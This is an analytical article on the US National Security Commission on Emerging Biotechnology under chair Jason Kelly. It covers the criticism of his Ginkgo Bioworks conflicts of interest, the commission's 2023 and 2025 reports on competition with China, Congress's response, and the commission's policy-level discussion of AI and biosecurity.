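# Jason Kelly and the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology

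## The commission and Jason Kelly's time as its chair, 2022 to 2024

Jason Kelly, co-founder and chief executive of the Boston biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, was the first chair of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), from the end of 2022 until September 2024. He continued to run Ginkgo while he was chair. The NSCEB is a temporary body in the legislative branch that advises the US Congress on what biotechnology means for defence and the economy. Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, succeeded Kelly as chair and signed the commission's final report with vice chair Michelle Rozo in April 2025.

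Emerging biotechnology covers newer methods of engineering living things, such as editing genes, writing DNA to order (DNA synthesis) and designing proteins with the help of AI. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Interim Report* (2023) defines the term more loosely, to include any novel biotechnology that comes from new knowledge or from a creative use of old knowledge. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025) is slightly more concrete. It describes a group of disciplines and techniques for engineering biology, with uses in medicine, agriculture and manufacturing, and gives the gene-editing tool CRISPR as an example.

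### What Ginkgo sells

Ginkgo became known for programming cells, which means changing the DNA of an organism such as yeast or a bacterium so that it produces something a customer wants. Its customers were in chemicals, drugs, food and energy, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Armed Services Committees Leadership Announces Chair and Vice Chair Selections*. Kelly (2024) told a House committee in *Growing Stakes* that by March 2024 the company was fifteen years old and publicly traded, with more than 1,200 employees and sites in Boston, California and Europe.

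Ginkgo sells biological data and laboratory research done largely by robots. While Kelly was chair, its biosecurity business also sold biosurveillance, which is routine sampling, for example of wastewater from aircraft, to detect disease agents early. Biosecurity means preventing biological material from being stolen, misused or used in a deliberate attack, and in wider use it includes spotting outbreaks. People often confuse it with biosafety, which means preventing accidents with biological material.

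While Kelly chaired the commission, his company had a commercial interest both in spreading biotechnology and in guarding against it. In February 2026, Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) announced that it would sell its biosecurity business and concentrate on autonomous laboratories, where AI plans the experiments, learns from the results and chooses the next ones. It planned to retire most of its laboratory benches and move its three research services onto one large automated lab in Boston. In the same release, the company said it would sell access to that lab as a cloud service, which researchers program and run remotely, and build such labs for customers. The biosecurity sale closed on 3 April 2026, according to a company filing (Ginkgo Bioworks, 2026), and the business now trades as Perimeter Systems, according to the buyer's law firm (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

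### The founding law

Ginkgo Bioworks supported the commission before Kelly had any part in it. Congress created the commission in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2022, one of the yearly laws that set military policy. When the Senate passed the final text in December 2021, Ginkgo applauded it in a statement. The company cited a McKinsey estimate that industrial uses of biology could have direct economic effects of up to $4 trillion a year within ten to twenty years, and added that much of this should come from applications like those its customers develop on its platform.

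Section 1091 of the act established the commission, whose website publishes the text as the U.S. Congress' *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2023). The commission's formal purpose is limited to examining emerging biotechnology, and making recommendations about it, as it bears on the missions of the Department of Defense, but the list of matters it is to consider is broad. The list includes global competitiveness, foreign investment, the workforce, the risks of military use, ethics, international standards, data sharing, and any other matter the commission deems relevant to national security. This scope allowed the commission to take up farm regulation, which it soon did.

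Congress split the twelve appointments evenly between the parties. The chair and the senior minority member of each chamber's armed services committee each chose two people, one sitting member of their own chamber and one outsider. The Speaker of the House, the House minority leader and the Senate's two party leaders chose one each. The two committee chairs jointly picked the commission's chair, and the two senior minority members picked the vice chair. Outsiders had to come from private civilian life and be recognized experts with professional experience in biotechnology, in its use by policymakers and military leaders, or in national security policy. That requirement matters for the later dispute because many of the top experts in emerging biotechnology work for companies that sell it.

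The commission had to submit an interim report one year after its establishment and a final report after two, and was to dissolve eighteen months later. It can demand information from any federal department, borrow staff, hire consultants and make any recommendation it chooses to Congress and the president. As an advisory body, it cannot regulate, award contracts or require anyone to act on its recommendations.

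Congress modeled the commission on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, according to McKenzie (2024) in *New Biotech Commission Issues Interim Report*. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had led that earlier commission and also got a seat on the new one.

### Kelly's appointment

The armed services leaders announced the first eight members in March 2022, and Inside Defense reported then that four seats were still open. The last four members were announced nine months later, along with the choice of Kelly as chair and Rozo as vice chair. Inside Defense listed the new members as Rozo, Schmidt, Angela Belcher and Dawn Meyerriecks, so Kelly must have been one of the original eight and a member for most of 2022 before he became chair.

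The committees selected Kelly as chair in 2022, although some accounts say January 2023. The Senate Armed Services Committee's announcement came from Jack Reed and Adam Smith as chairmen and Jim Inhofe and Mike Rogers as ranking members, a line-up that ended when a new Congress convened on 3 January 2023. Cooper (2023), in *Legislative Leaders Name Members of National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology*, wrote that day that the news had come out on Friday, which was 30 December 2022. Some accounts probably give the later date because most of the press coverage followed in the new year.

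Rozo had worked on biotechnology at the Pentagon and then been director of technology and national security at the National Security Council. The four legislators were Senators Young and Alex Padilla and Representatives Stephanie Bice and Ro Khanna. Belcher ran the biological engineering department at MIT, where Kelly had earned his doctorate, and Meyerriecks had been the CIA's deputy director for science and technology. The remaining seats went to Schmidt and to three people with defence careers: Paul Arcangeli, a former staff director of the House Armed Services Committee; Dov Zakheim, a former chief financial officer of the Pentagon; and Alexander Titus, who had overseen biotechnology there.

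All this was late under section 1091 as Congress first passed it, which gave the leaders 45 days from the commission's establishment to fill the seats and said that any seat still empty after that would lapse. The last four seats did not lapse, however, and the timetable in effect started again. The commission dated the start of its work to December 2022, held its first official meeting in April 2023, and promised a final report for December 2024, most of a year after the original deadline.

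### The dispute over conflicts of interest

Complaints began before the commission had met. CNBC reported on 31 January 2023 that Schmidt could keep the stakes in biotechnology companies that he held through a venture firm, First Spark Ventures, as Becker's Hospital Review noted in *Former Google CEO to serve on federal biotech commission*. The other members could also keep their biotechnology investments. Fierce Biotech's *Chutes & Ladders*, also citing CNBC, described the concern that a member could profit if new federal spending on biotechnology went to a company the member held shares in.

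Kelly was the clearest case because he ran a company in the field and chaired the body advising on it. STAT's *Ginkgo CEO chairs biotech commission, Medtronic overuse, & what's a 'free' vaccine?* (2023), a newsletter of 17 February, reported that he would keep his post and his 6% stake in Ginkgo, then worth more than $100 million. Titus, too, was by then an executive at a gene-editing company, Colossal. The critics feared that business interests would come ahead of national security. An ethics lawyer pointed to the word "independent" in the founding law and told STAT, "This is not an independent commission." In March, *Biotech commission accused of conflicts of interest* (2023), a news item in the journal *Nature Biotechnology*, described the same unease about executives and investors helping to shape defence spending without a conflict-of-interest policy.

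Congress already knew that commissioners from industry could have conflicts of interest, and the issue had been in the news before the committees chose Kelly. In October 2022 CNBC reported that Schmidt had invested privately in Beacon, a start-up that used AI in its supply-chain products, five months after joining the earlier commission on AI. CNBC found no indication that he had broken an ethics rule or the law. The AI commission was by design an outside group of industry people, including executives from Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft.

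John Pelissero, a government ethics scholar at Santa Clara University, disagreed. His comments to STAT appear in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Ginkgo Chief Jason Kelly is Chairing a Federal Biotech Advisory Group*. He argued that most such commissions advise the executive branch, where regulators can turn advice into policy at once. This one advised Congress, which is slow, so its members would be "like one step removed" from policy and might wait years to learn whether Congress had followed their advice. He also saw nothing unethical in Congress wanting people immersed in an industry to advise it on that industry.

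The second half of that reply is stronger than the first. Section 1091 practically calls for people like Kelly, and it is hard to see how a commission could understand the business of engineering cells without someone who does it. But the commission turned out to be closer to policy than Pelissero expected. Four of its twelve members sat in Congress and could introduce its ideas themselves. In May 2024, while Kelly was still chair, the commission made a set of proposals for the Department of Defense. By December, seven months later, Congress had written provisions derived from them into the next defence authorization act, as the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (2024) announced.

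The commission had some ethics rules, so the complaint that it had none is slightly too strong. The U.S. Congress made the outside members count as federal employees and bound all members to the ethics rules that govern House and Senate staff. The commission could accept gifts of goods and services, but not money, and had to document them and avoid even the appearance of a conflict. Whoever had appointed a member could remove that member for cause if three quarters of those serving agreed. But section 1091 does not require members to sell shares, publish their holdings or stand aside from discussions that involve their own companies, and those requirements would have answered the critics.

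The critics objected to the arrangement. In February 2023 Kelly had not yet chaired an official meeting, so they had no conduct as chair to object to.

Kelly's later conduct shows how hard it was to keep his two jobs apart. Writing as chair in *Teaming up to build our bio future*, a 2024 article for an industry news site, he asked companies how federal agencies could work with them and invited them to find him at the industry's June convention in San Diego. In February 2024 his company hosted members of Congress at its Boston site. Ginkgo Bioworks (2024) compared its facilities there to chip factories and cloud data centres, as infrastructure that a competitive bioeconomy would depend on. Some weeks later Kelly testified before the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, and began by saying that he was speaking as Ginkgo's chief executive and not as chair of the commission.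 He was right to say so, but it may not have made much difference to the listeners, since he was giving a company's view of biotechnology policy while also leading Congress's official review of it.

### The interim report of December 2023

The main product of Kelly's time as chair is the interim report, which opens with a message from him and Rozo. They judged that the United States still led the world in biotechnology, forty-five years after the California company Genentech produced synthetic human insulin, and that China was spending billions with the intent of overtaking it. In the section titled "China's sprint to close the gap", the commissioners mostly gave evidence of intentions and inputs: biotechnology's place in the last three Five-Year Plans, recruitment of talent, relatively high research spending, and a national policy of blurring the line between civilian and military work.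 They did not measure how wide the gap was. The commissioners were much more alarmed in their final report of April 2025.

The commissioners also defined national security broadly, to include defence, economic competitiveness, food and energy supply, and geopolitical influence. Under that definition, nearly any policy that helped American biotechnology firms was a security policy. The commissioners complained that talk of biotechnology in much of the Department of Defense was overwhelmingly about bioweapons. They argued that biology could also supply fuels, explosives, body armour and medicines made close to the battlefield, and that the department was slow to see this.

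Most of the document is a plan of work under three headings. One was to prepare the government through clearer regulation, better coordination between agencies and more staff who understand biology. Another was to speed up innovation. American firms often go overseas to test a process at pilot scale because so few domestic plants exist, and the commission was considering loan guarantees, tax incentives and public-private ventures to attract investment in new ones. The last was to protect against misuse. The commissioners noted that no codified best practices existed for screening orders of synthetic DNA, and said they would look at how to codify some. They also mentioned wastewater monitoring as a way to catch biological threats early.

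Ginkgo sold biosurveillance at the time and would have benefited from more federal demand for engineered products. Critics had this overlap in mind, but it is weak evidence of anything improper, because almost any plan to strengthen American biotechnology would help a large American biotechnology company, whoever drafted it. The list of people the commission consulted is perhaps better evidence of its outlook. Roughly half of the organisations it had dealt with by November 2023 were from industry: about 174 companies and industry associations, compared with 60 government bodies, 51 international entities, 33 colleges and universities, and 22 think tanks and research centres.

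AI is a small part of the report. Kelly and Rozo wrote that convergence with AI was speeding up biotechnology, and the commissioners pointed to software that predicts a protein's structure from its genetic sequence, which helps in designing drugs. The commissioners planned to encourage such tools, ensure there was enough good biological data to train them, and explore safeguards, since "advanced computing systems could be misused". They left the general risks of AI to other government bodies that had already studied them. The commission covered AI in more depth in its 2024 white papers.

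The concrete proposals were about farming, for a practical reason. Congress had begun to renew the Farm Bill, the large periodic law on agriculture, and the commission wanted to get something into it. It drafted three bills:

- The Agriculture and National Security Act would put a senior adviser for national security in the office of the Secretary of Agriculture. The department would also have to report every two years on weak points such as foreign purchases of farmland and intellectual property.
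- The Agriculture Biotechnology Coordination Act would create an office of biotechnology policy inside the Department of Agriculture.
- The Biotechnology Oversight Coordination Act would set up a committee of the agencies that regulate biotechnology, with the White House's science office in the chair.

The third bill concerned how the United States regulates biotechnology products. No single law covers them. Since 1986 the country has divided them among existing agencies, so a tomato engineered to resist a virus can fall under the Food and Drug Administration as food, the Department of Agriculture as a plant and the Environmental Protection Agency as a pesticide. The White House was supposed to coordinate the agencies, but no statute required it to, and the interim report describes the results as inconsistent from one administration to the next. The bill would have given the agencies 180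 days to agree on one process for identifying organisms that could have arisen naturally or through ordinary breeding. It would also have required them to publish how long their reviews take. The commissioners had not decided how much further to go, and were still weighing piecemeal fixes, a single process and a mix of the two.

They also endorsed four existing bills, three of which commissioners had sponsored: Padilla's on plant biostimulants, Khanna's on food supply chains and Young's on a synthetic biology centre at the Department of Agriculture. In a letter, they urged the Secretary of Commerce to favour biotechnology when choosing regional technology hubs. Of the 31 hubs the department announced in October 2023, 11 were related to biotechnology, though the letter's effect on that number is unknown. In other letters, they asked Congress and the Secretary of Defense to protect money for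 biomanufacturing under the Defense Production Act, an account that appropriators in both chambers had proposed to cut.

### The change of chair

On 12 September 2024 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (2024) announced that Young would be its new chair. Kelly gave his reason in a statement thanking his colleagues for their support "as I return to focusing all of my attention on Ginkgo". He also thanked Rogers, by then chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, and urged Congress to act urgently on biotechnology.

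Reed and Rogers thanked him in turn for eighteen months of service, which fits the first meeting in April 2023 better than his selection the previous December. They called his perspective invaluable and described companies like Ginkgo as integral to the government's work on biotechnology and national security. They treated his connection to Ginkgo, which critics had objected to, as an asset. BioCentury's *Peter Maag resigns as Kyverna CEO* (2024), a round-up of management changes, listed Kelly as stepping down from the advisory group. No documented account of another reason for his departure has come to light, and the conflict-of-interest dispute was by then a year and a half old.

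Young, who replaced Kelly as chair, had been on the commission from the start. As a sitting senator, he could introduce the commission's bills himself, which Kelly, a company executive, could not. Kelly's seat seems to have stayed empty, since the commission's *About the Commissioners* lists eleven members, four from Congress and seven others. The final report was due in December 2024 according to the interim report, but it was delayed until early 2025.

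## The April 2025 report on competition with China, and what Congress did with it

The commission published its final report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*, on 8 April 2025, seven months after Kelly left. People with the right clearance can ask for a classified annex. The research ran from April 2023 to February 2025, so Kelly was chair for about seventeen of those twenty-two months. The eleven remaining commissioners approved the report unanimously.

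The commission consulted more than 1,800 people from over thirty countries, visited sites across the United States, and reviewed classified and unclassified material. Readers without a clearance cannot check any part of the case that rests on classified evidence, so the public argument depends on the published figures, some of which are strong and some much weaker than they look.

### From a lead to a three-year window

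The commissioners concluded that China "is quickly ascending to biotechnology dominance". They wrote that the United States had to act within three years or risk a setback from which it might never recover. In December 2023, with Kelly as chair, the commission had judged that the United States still led. Young and Rozo acknowledged the change in their opening letter, writing that the United States was now "falling behind in key areas".

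The commissioners said the US government had three years to act, which means until April 2028. They did not say when China would overtake the United States, and they gave no calculation for the three-year figure. BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* turned this into a warning that America would lose its preeminence within three years unless the government acted.

It is also unclear what had changed since the interim report. Most of the statistics on China's rise stop in 2023 or earlier: 2019 for patents and pharmaceutical output, 2021 for the market value of Chinese firms, 2022 for drug ingredients, and 2023 for clinical trials and scientific papers. Some of the 2023 numbers may have come out too late for the interim report, but the facts can't have changed as much in sixteen months as the commission's judgement of them did.

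The commissioners were not entirely consistent about it either. In the chapter on government coordination, they wrote that "for now, the United States enjoys the global lead in biotechnology". And most of the "key areas" are complaints about American policy. A Congressional Research Service summary lists them as the lack of a federal strategy, inadequate funding, and trouble with commercializing products, fostering innovation, attracting talent and working with allies. Several of these would be problems even if China had no biotechnology industry.

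### What the figures measure

The best evidence compares China with the United States or the world on the same scale. Companies based in China launched 3 percent of clinical trials in 2013 and 28 percent in 2023. The chart's heading gives this as a 25 percent increase, but it is an increase of 25 percentage points, or a ninefold rise in share. In synthetic biology, the American share of the most-cited papers fell from 45 percent in 2010 to 7 percent in 2023, while the Chinese share rose from 13 percent to 60 percent. Citations are an imperfect measure because scientists in a large research community cite each other, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

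The market value of Chinese biotechnology firms is less convincing evidence. It grew 100-fold from 2016 to 2021, to $300 billion, but the figures end in 2021, at the peak of a worldwide boom in biotechnology shares.

The commissioners also claimed that China's spending on biopharmaceutical research and development rose 400-fold in a decade. They presented the rise as an example of China's "massive investments" but did not give the starting or final amount, or explain whether they were counting government money, company money or both. A 400-fold rise in ten years requires growth of about 82 percent a year, which is plausible only from a tiny base. A tiny base is hard to reconcile with the commissioners' own account, in which Beijing named biotechnology a "strategic emerging industry" in 2011 and backed it with financing and subsidies. The figure probably covers a narrow category of spending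 that barely existed a decade earlier. It is evidence of fast growth, but readers cannot use it to compare China with the United States without knowing the amounts.

The other headline number comes from an industry group's 2024 survey of American biopharmaceutical companies, which found that 79 percent depended on Chinese companies for at least some component of their manufacturing. A firm that buys one ingredient from a Chinese contractor therefore counts the same as a firm that makes everything in China. The figure doesn't measure how much of the companies' output depends on Chinese suppliers or how quickly they could switch.

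Later in the text, the commissioners dropped the words "at least some component" and concluded that the industry was "utterly reliant" on a single company, WuXi AppTec. The survey result can't support that conclusion, because it counts WuXi together with other Chinese contractors. The trade figures are also more modest, with China supplying up to 28 percent of America's imports of active pharmaceutical ingredients from 2014 to 2022.

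### WuXi AppTec and the theory of strangulation

WuXi AppTec makes drugs and their ingredients under contract for other companies. It had 38,000 employees and almost $6 billion in revenue in 2023, and it makes essential ingredients for medicines that treat leukaemia, lymphoma, obesity and HIV. The commissioners called it the new Huawei, after the Chinese telecoms company that the US government spent years trying to remove from Western networks.

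They gave two explanations for WuXi's success. One is that it bought American firms to get their technology and had generous support from the Chinese state. The other is that it is very good at its job, with a reputation for solving the hardest manufacturing problems in as little as a week. Both may be true, but if customers stay because of the quality of its work, banning WuXi does not produce an American company that can replace it.

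The most serious charge is that WuXi passed American intellectual property to the Chinese government, which the company has denied. The commissioners made this charge in half a sentence of the executive summary and did not say there what WuXi handed over or when.

WuXi is the commissioners' main example of a three-step pattern in which China steals a technology, scales it up, and strangles its rivals once it controls the market. They had decent evidence that Chinese firms acquire American technology, often legally. In 2017 two Chinese companies bought Ritedose, a drug manufacturer in South Carolina, for $605 million, about 25 percent more than other buyers had offered. In 2022 the Chinese firm Huafon bought DuPont's biomaterials business. The federal committee that screens foreign investments approved the sale with conditions meant to limit the transfer of sensitive intellectual property,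 but according to the commissioners, Huafon got the intellectual property anyway.

The commissioners had to illustrate strangling with an example from another industry. In late 2024 China cut off American access to gallium and germanium, two minerals used in semiconductors. The commissioners cited a government estimate that a complete cut-off could cost the American economy $3.4 billion, or about 0.01 percent of GDP. They argued that losing the biotechnology race would be far worse, but did not estimate the cost.

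The commissioners opened the report with a story they labelled as fiction. Researchers in Shanghai develop a drug that effectively ends cancer, and Americans come to rely on it. When tensions over Taiwan reach a breaking point, Beijing withholds the drug, American doctors ration what is left, and crowds demand that the United States abandon Taiwan. The story is a fair way to explain why dependence on a rival might matter in a crisis, but it is not evidence that such a crisis is likely. The same goes for the genetically enhanced Chinese soldiers who appear elsewhere in the report, and for forecasts such as mining the moon and Mars with microbes by the 2050s.

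The warning that America could never catch up is also a forecast, and the commissioners' account of semiconductors is evidence against it. They wrote that the United States had "all but lost" the ability to make the most advanced chips, but that it again became a global hub for making them after Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act in 2022.

### Speeding up America and slowing China

The commissioners proposed a "two-track strategy: make America innovate faster, and slow China down". They made 49 recommendations, and in 18 of them they wrote that Congress "must", rather than "should", act.

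The commission mainly asked for at least $15 billion over five years to draw more private capital into American biotechnology. That is $3 billion a year, or about a quarter of one percent of the 2027 defence budget. The commission argued that spending the money early would avoid a later rescue on the scale of the CHIPS Act.

The request is based on a gap in private funding, which is a more specific argument than the rhetoric about China. Venture capitalists will pay to develop a new biological product, and private equity firms will pay to expand production of a proven one. Between those stages, a company has to build expensive equipment to learn whether its process works at scale, and few investors want to fund that. Customers are also wary, because a late delivery from an untested supplier can hold up their own production. Bankruptcies among biotechnology companies reached a ten-year peak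 in 2023.

Several proposals address that gap. An Independence Investment Fund, with a manager from outside government, would invest in technology start-ups that matter for national and economic security. The Departments of Energy and Commerce would develop a network of plants where companies could test production before going to market. Some agencies would promise in advance to buy products. Regulators would create simple routes to market and exempt familiar products from unnecessary rules. These regulatory changes build on the farming and food proposals the commission made under Kelly.

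The president would appoint a director to lead a new National Biotechnology Coordination Office in the White House. The director would write a national strategy, coordinate the agencies and help streamline regulation. The director would also hold a post in the White House budget office and oversee what each agency spends on biotechnology. The budget post is probably the important part, since earlier attempts at coordination had no senior official in charge.

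Recommendation 2.5b would stop companies that work with national security agencies or the Department of Health and Human Services from using certain Chinese biotechnology suppliers. Public companies would have to disclose where they depend on a single source in a country of concern. In section 3.3, the commissioners asked for rules to keep American capital out of Chinese biotechnology that could pose a security risk. They were more cautious about exports, recommending only that the Department of Commerce "consider" blocking sales to China of specific, highly sophisticated items. They reasoned that because biotechnology supply chains spread across many countries, poorly designed controls could hurt American firms more than Chinese ones.

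### The price of cutting ties

If 79 percent of companies use Chinese manufacturers, as the survey found, a broad ban would disrupt most of the industry it is meant to protect. The commissioners partly accepted this. They wrote that the country should be ready to use more expensive alternatives, and that small companies often have to choose between doing business with China and going out of business. They argued that protection "must go hand in hand with promotion", so that firms leaving a Chinese supplier have another supplier to use. This approach is reasonable as long as Congress provides both protection and promotion.

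Cutting ties with Chinese scientists has a similar drawback. If Chinese researchers now write 60 percent of the most-cited papers in synthetic biology, American laboratories that stop working with them lose contact with much of the best work in the field. The commissioners wanted new green cards for biotechnology talent, "especially from allied and partner countries", and better vetting of foreign nationals. They also allowed for work with China on biosafety and biosecurity standards "where prudent". In *Allies in Innovation*, Rostoum (2026) makes a related argument for pooling talent, capital and research with Europe to keep China from dominating. Allies could replace some of the lost collaboration, but probably not all of it.

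BioCentury pointed out that the commission had finished its work before the Trump administration froze billions of dollars in research funding to elite universities, made deep cuts to the National Institutes of Health's in-house research and pushed out a quarter of the Food and Drug Administration's staff. The cuts fell on strengths that the commissioners had advised the country to use in competing, such as its research institutions and its appeal to foreign talent. Losing so many staff also makes it harder for the FDA to approve products faster. The cuts arguably make the commission's case more urgent, since the commissioners had already complained that federal research spending had fallen from nearly 2 percent of GDP in the 1960s to 0.6 percent.

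### What Congress did

Congress has mostly taken up the proposals that restrict China or concern the Pentagon, and has been much slower with those that need new money or a new White House office.

| Recommendation | Form it took | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| White House coordination office (1.1a) | National Biotechnology Initiative Act | Introduced April 2025; submitted as a defence amendment in June 2026; not law |
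| Senior biotechnology officials in agencies (1.2a) | Biotechnology Management Office at the Pentagon | In existence by June 2026 |
| Investment fund (2.2a) | Independence Investment Fund Act | Submitted as a defence amendment in 2026 |
| Test plants for manufacturing (2.3a) | Two bills, for the Energy and Commerce departments | Submitted as defence amendments in 2026 |
| Critical infrastructure protection (2.4a) | Cybersecurity bills in both chambers | Proposed September 2026 |
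| Disclosure of supply chain weak points (2.5a) | Amendment to the 2027 defence bill | Submitted in 2026 |
| Ban on certain Chinese suppliers (2.5b) | BIOSECURE Act | Law since December 2025 |

The supplier ban is the clearest success. The House passed the compromise defence bill for fiscal 2026, which included the ban, by 312 votes to 112 on 10 December 2025, according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). The president signed it eight days later. The ban restricts the use of equipment or services from "biotechnology companies of concern" by federal agencies and anyone who receives a federal grant or loan, according to Goodwin Procter's *BIOSECURE Act Included in Final Draft NDAA Compromise Text* (2025).

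The commission can claim only part of the credit, because the House had already passed an earlier version in September 2024. The White House budget office has until 18 December 2026 to publish its list of companies, and the ban will start only after the government revises its procurement rules.

The same defence bill gave the Pentagon a larger role in biotechnology. Breaking Defense's *Biotech boosters win big in both HASC, SASC defense policy bills* (2025) describes the committee drafts from that July, which called for a department-wide strategy and guidelines on ethical use. The Senate draft also called for a management office, led by a senior official with relevant experience, to coordinate the work. These measures were relatively easy to pass because the armed services committees could write them into the yearly defence act themselves.

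The National Biotechnology Initiative Act, which would create the White House office, has not had that advantage. Lawmakers introduced it in both chambers soon after the report came out, with Young sponsoring it in the Senate. In June 2026 Bice, one of the House members on the commission, offered the text as an amendment to the defence bill for fiscal 2027 (Bice, 2026). Khanna, the commission's House Democrat, co-sponsored the amendment, which was one of thirteen listed in NSCEB's *Biotech Amendments in the FY27 NDAA Process*.

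The House apparently never voted on the initiative. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists the amendments debated on the floor, mostly in order of their sponsors' names, and the initiative is not where Bice's amendment would be. The House did adopt smaller measures by voice vote, such as a directive for the Pentagon to prioritize partnerships with universities that do research in hypersonics, biotechnology and AI.

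Another of the thirteen was the Agriculture and National Security Act, which the commission had drafted for its interim report in 2023. Two and a half years later, the commission was still looking for a law that could include it.

The Senate Armed Services Committee was again more receptive. Its 2027 bill would stop certain entities that work with the Pentagon from giving sensitive synthetic biology information to foreign entities of concern, according to NSCEB's *Senate Committee Again Advances Biotech Priorities for Defense* (2026). The committee also asked for a review of whether military product specifications put biological products at a disadvantage. Fourteen months after the commission announced that the United States was falling behind, the committee still wanted a Pentagon briefing on how American biotechnology compares with that of the country's nearest rivals.

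The fiscal 2027 bill then ran into disputes unrelated to biotechnology. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 in July 2026, after Republican leaders arranged to merge it later with a contested bill on voter eligibility (Breaking Defense, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026). Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version over the war with Iran and the growth in defence spending. The provisions in the House bill and the Senate committee's draft were still only proposals in mid-October, when Cooper and Burke (2026) compared them in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

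Provisions in a defence act still need separate bills to fund them. Congress has not passed the commission's $15 billion programme, and its central parts, the investment fund and test plants, were still only bills in 2026. In the argument about cost, the commissioners defended the supplier ban by pairing it with help for American manufacturers, but Congress has so far enacted the ban without most of that help.

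### The commission after its report

By law, the commission had eighteen months after publication to promote its recommendations before it dissolved. *Understanding the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Report*, a commentary from the think tank CSIS, describes the plan for that period as seeking new legislation and working with the regulatory agencies. The work was close to lobbying, as each month the commission picked out a bill in its newsletter and encouraged readers to advocate for its ideas. In June 2026 it welcomed the House committee's defence bill in *Biotech Further Cemented as Top Tech Priority for Defense* (2026). It visited Seattle that August and published a paper on fertilizer in October. The eighteen months ended on 8 October 2026, so the paper must be among the commission's last products unless Congress extended its term.

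That September, Young was still pressing for the coordination office's central idea, telling Fierce Biotech that he wanted a biotechnology leader in the White House who "has the president's ear" (Maddox, 2026, *Why a US senator wants a biotech leader in the White House*). The same day, Starks (2026) reported in *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA to step up cyber* on a bipartisan proposal for the federal cybersecurity agency to protect biotechnology, biomanufacturing and genomic data, because the industry has no critical infrastructure designation of its own.

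The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, where Kelly testified in 2024, published a report with its own biotechnology recommendations in November 2026. Within weeks, it publicized endorsements from the private sector in *Endorsements Roll In for Select Committee’s Biotech Policy Recommendations* (2026).

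## The commission on AI, biology and biosecurity, from the 2024 white papers to the final report

In January 2024, a month after the interim report and while Kelly was still chair, the commission's staff published four short white papers on AI in biotechnology, which the commission calls AIxBio. The staff wrote them with advice from the commissioners. The first three carry a note that their content does not necessarily represent the commission's official position, while the fourth presents its policy options as ideas the commission was considering before it made official recommendations. The papers deal with the risks of AI models more directly than the final report does. The National Academies reprinted them in *Workshop Background Reading* (2024).

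### Chatbots and biological design tools

The staff distinguished two kinds of AI model. Chatbots such as ChatGPT learn from huge amounts of text, mostly from the internet, and anyone can use them. Biological design tools learn from genetic sequences, microscope images and molecular structures, and predict or design things like proteins. In 2024 people needed a good grasp of biology and computer science to use these tools.

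The danger a model poses therefore depends on its type and on the user's laboratory skill and intentions. In a table of the combinations, the staff listed false confidence as the risk for an amateur with a chatbot, since a novice might wrongly believe they knew everything needed to make a weapon. The staff saw no current concern about experts using chatbots or amateurs using design tools. They worried that an expert with a design tool might create a more harmful pathogen or one that evades screening.

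The staff judged that chatbots did not significantly increase the risk of a bioweapon, because chatbots only repeated what was already on the internet and laboratory work takes hands-on training. The second reason is stronger than the first. Published information can still be hard to find and understand, and the staff wrote that chatbots could help experts troubleshoot experiments. Chatbots could give the same help to a scientist with harmful aims. The staff also admitted that hardly anyone had measured these risks.

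The first risk on their list was that America would use AI too little and fall behind its competitors. They also listed weapons and the time and money wasted when a model makes wrong predictions.

Most of the policy options in the last paper would promote AI in biology, for example with better data, more computing power and shared automated laboratories. A few concern oversight. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, could oversee an independent group that assesses the risks of AI models. Agencies and journals could agree on when to publish the code of potentially harmful models.

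### What the biosecurity groups wanted added

Four organisations sent a joint response in April 2024: the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the Federation of American Scientists, the biology programme of the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Scowcroft Institute at Texas A&M. In *Response to the NSCEB’s Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options*, Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues (2024) supported the options but asked for more obligations. They wanted developers of highly capable models to test them for pandemic-level risks before release and reduce any they found, and a federal agency to audit the tests. They noted that it was unclear whether any agency had the authority to do that, or to act if a model turned out to be dangerous.

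They also wanted the law to require DNA suppliers to screen every customer and order, whoever was paying. Cloud laboratories would have to verify their users and samples and keep logs of experiments. Developers of the riskiest design tools would consider controlling access to them, although academic scientists usually share such tools openly. They thought it was a mistake to rely on journals, because by the time a paper reaches a publisher, its authors have already shared the information.

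Hopkins and colleagues gave priority to a narrow danger, AI that makes it easier to bring back viruses with pandemic potential or to create new ones. They argued that rules aimed at this danger would leave the vast majority of work unaffected. This is a good answer to the complaint that safety rules hold back research, although someone still has to recognize the dangerous projects early.

The commission's staff wanted to compare America with its rivals so that oversight would not reduce any American advantage. Hopkins and colleagues replied that oversight should mainly protect the public.

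### The plan for biological data

In the final report, the commissioners treated AI mainly as a user of biological data, and they thought America's data was in poor shape. Agencies, companies and even laboratories in the same organisation store it differently, so combining datasets to answer one question can take months.

NSCEB proposed a Web of Biological Data (4.1a), a single point of entry that the Department of Energy would create and one of its national laboratories would manage. For two years the laboratory would work with existing datasets and test the system with NIST. Then it would start connecting all federally funded biological data.

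A single point of access is of little use if the datasets behind it are incompatible, so NIST would write standards for AI-ready data (4.1b). It would spend two years defining the term and making sure researchers found the definition workable. At a minimum, researchers would supply raw data with machine-readable descriptions and the experiment's controls, and other software could access the data within a year of collection. Over the next three years, the standards would become mandatory for large federally funded datasets, with some exemptions.

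The commissioners also wanted new data, especially on plants, animals, microbes and fungi. The Department of the Interior would sequence the genomes of organisms on public lands (4.1c), starting with five national parks, then twenty more, then other federal land. The National Science Foundation would link existing cloud laboratories into a network and pay for at least five more (4.1d). Few researchers can afford to build their own automated laboratory, but a shared one can produce the large, consistent datasets that AI models need. This recommendation is also close to Ginkgo's current business.

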